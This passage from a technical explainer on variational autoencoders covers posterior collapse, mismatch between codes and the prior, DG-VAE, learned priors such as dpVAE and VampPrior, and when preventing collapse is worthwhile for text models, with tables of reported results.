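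The effect on prior samples depends on δ. On Omniglot, Demisse scored 256 prior samples from each model with an ELBO. Samples with δ = 1.19 scored −1776, the best of any model compared, including the ordinary VAE. With δ = 1.01, reconstructions were sharper, but the samples scored −2167 and looked worse. An ELBO for generated images does not compare them with real ones, so the images themselves are more direct evidence. They suggest that a moderate reduction in noise can help both reconstruction and generation, while a large one improves reconstruction but makes generation worse.

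### Why informative codes can harm prior samples

The codes of N training items can carry at most ln N nats of information about which item was encoded, so any part of the average KL beyond ln N must come from a mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior.

Suppose there are two training items, with encoder means of 1 and −1. Their codes can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

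| Encoder's standard deviation | KL term (nats) | Mismatch (nats) | Prior draws more than two standard deviations from both means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | At least 0.13 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | At least 1.61 | 81% |

With the smaller standard deviation, the two items are almost impossible to confuse, so reconstruction is excellent. But four out of five codes drawn from the prior fall in regions where the decoder received almost no training.

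Bhalodia and colleagues call such gaps "pockets". They also describe "leaks", which are regions that contain training codes but where samples from the prior rarely fall, so some kinds of item are missing from the generated samples. In their example with two crescents of points, one model almost never generated the end of a crescent because the codes for those points lay too far out.

The same limit applies to the Yahoo results, where the mutual information stopped at 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of the number of test texts (10,000). With a KL weight of 0.1, at least 74 of the 83.7 nats of KL were therefore mismatch. Some mismatch is tolerable, since free bits with 16 nats left at least 7 nats of it and still had the best held-out loss. A decoder that generalises well can give sensible output for codes between those of training items.

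Zhang and colleagues designed DG-VAE to avoid both collapse and mismatch. It drops the KL term for individual items and instead compares the codes of a whole batch with the prior, one dimension at a time:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_B(z_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)).$$

Here q_B is the distribution of codes in the batch. Each item can have a distinctive code as long as the batch as a whole follows the prior. When the group calculated the penalty over groups of one item, the method reduced to an ordinary VAE and collapsed. Larger groups gave more informative codes:

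| Items per group | KL term (nats) | Reconstruction loss (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) | Dimensions matching the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 330.7 | 330.7 | 32 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 318.3 | 330.4 | 32 |
| 32 | 65.2 | 294.1 | 355.4 | 32 |

The group concludes that DG-VAE solves both problems, but the held-out loss does not support this for Yahoo. With 32 items per group, the loss is 25 nats worse than under collapse, although every dimension matches the prior. Matching each dimension separately is not enough. If two dimensions always had the same value, each could follow a standard Gaussian while all the codes lay on a line. In the last row, at least 56 of the 65.2 nats must come from a mismatch in how the dimensions combine.

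DG-VAE scored highest in a test of moving between two Yahoo texts. Points between the two texts' codes were decoded greedily, and the score measured how much wording the outputs shared with both texts. The collapsed VAE produced the same plain sentence every time. Because the points lie between the codes of real texts, the test gives little evidence about codes drawn from the prior.

### Learning a prior that fits the codes

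Instead of forcing the codes to match a fixed prior, researchers can change the prior to match the codes. The dpVAE of Bhalodia and colleagues does this with an invertible network g, trained together with the encoder and decoder. To generate an item, the model draws z₀ from a standard Gaussian, converts it to a code z = g⁻¹(z₀), and decodes that code. The network can stretch and bend the Gaussian until it covers the regions that the codes occupy. The density of the new prior is

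$$p(z) = p_0(g(z))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|,$$

where p₀ is the standard Gaussian density. The determinant accounts for how much g stretches the space around each code.

The group tested six types of VAE on three image datasets. The learned prior improved the Fréchet inception distance of prior samples in all 18 comparisons. For the ordinary VAE, the distance fell from 137.4 to 129.0 on MNIST, from 78.9 to 50.8 on photographs of house numbers, and from 81.4 to 71.5 on CelebA faces. Held-out likelihood did not always improve.

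A learned prior also nearly removes the disadvantage of the Mutual Information Machine. Livne and colleagues used VampPrior, which averages the encoder's distributions for a set of learned artificial inputs. The table gives held-out losses in nats for models with autoregressive decoders.

| Data | Gaussian prior, MIM | Gaussian prior, VAE | Learned prior, MIM | Learned prior, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
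| MNIST | 115.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 244.0 | 224.7 | 224.9 | 224.0 |
| Omniglot | 126.1 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 90.7 |

Most of the disadvantage therefore came from using a Gaussian prior for clustered codes. The VAE still had the better likelihood on every dataset. A learned prior does not prevent collapse by itself. Alemi and colleagues trained a model with a learned prior on synthetic data, and it still collapsed.

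Fitting a second model after training is often simpler, because the VAE itself stays unchanged:

1. Train the VAE with a light enough penalty to keep its codes informative.
2. Encode the training items and draw codes from the resulting distributions.
3. Fit a flexible generative model r(z), such as a diffusion model, to these codes.
4. To generate an item, draw a code from r(z) instead of the original prior and decode it.

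DrugDiff, mentioned earlier, works this way. The split of the KL term shows the possible gain. If r(z) replaces the prior, the average KL term becomes

$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,r(z)).$$

The first part stays the same as the fit improves, and the second shrinks. In the ten-dimensional MNIST model that Hoffman and Johnson measured, a perfect fit would remove 8.35 of the 19.17 nats.

Even a second model that matches the aggregate posterior exactly can't correct errors in the decoder. In the equal-bit example, with a factorised decoder and the Gaussian encoder, about 27% of the prior samples mixed 0s and 1s. Drawing codes from the second model would reduce this to about 11%. The remaining errors occur because the encoder's distributions for the two strings overlap.

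If the second model fits the aggregate posterior perfectly, sampling from it is the same as picking a random training item and encoding it. When the codes are informative enough to identify each item, the decoded samples are reconstructions of training items. The second model has to generalise beyond the codes in its training set, so anyone who uses this repair should check the samples for copies.

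### When only samples are wanted

Preventing collapse may seem unnecessary if the only goal is to generate realistic items. Menon and colleagues partly agree, noting that a collapsed model can still meet some of the goals of generative modelling, although it fails to learn useful codes.

The objection is largely right for autoregressive decoders that sample their tokens. The best method in the Yahoo comparison improved the held-out loss by 5 nats compared with a collapsed model. The texts average 81 words, so this lowers per-word perplexity by about 6%. Several methods with more informative codes made the loss worse.

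If the latent code is not needed, a plain autoregressive model can replace the VAE. It needs no encoder or KL schedule, and it gives the exact likelihood of an item instead of a lower bound. It is enough when users want varied items from the whole distribution, can accept generating one token at a time, and need no more control than a fixed opening or a label provides.

Preventing collapse is worthwhile when users need the control described earlier, such as searching for items with a desired property. It also matters for samples when the decoder generates many positions at once or decodes greedily. In these cases, the held-out loss and a comparison of prior samples with real data are better guides to how strong the prevention should be than the number of active dimensions. On Yahoo, BN-VAE had all 32 dimensions active at both settings of γ, but its held-out loss was 3 nats lower than under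 collapse at one setting and 13 nats higher at the other.
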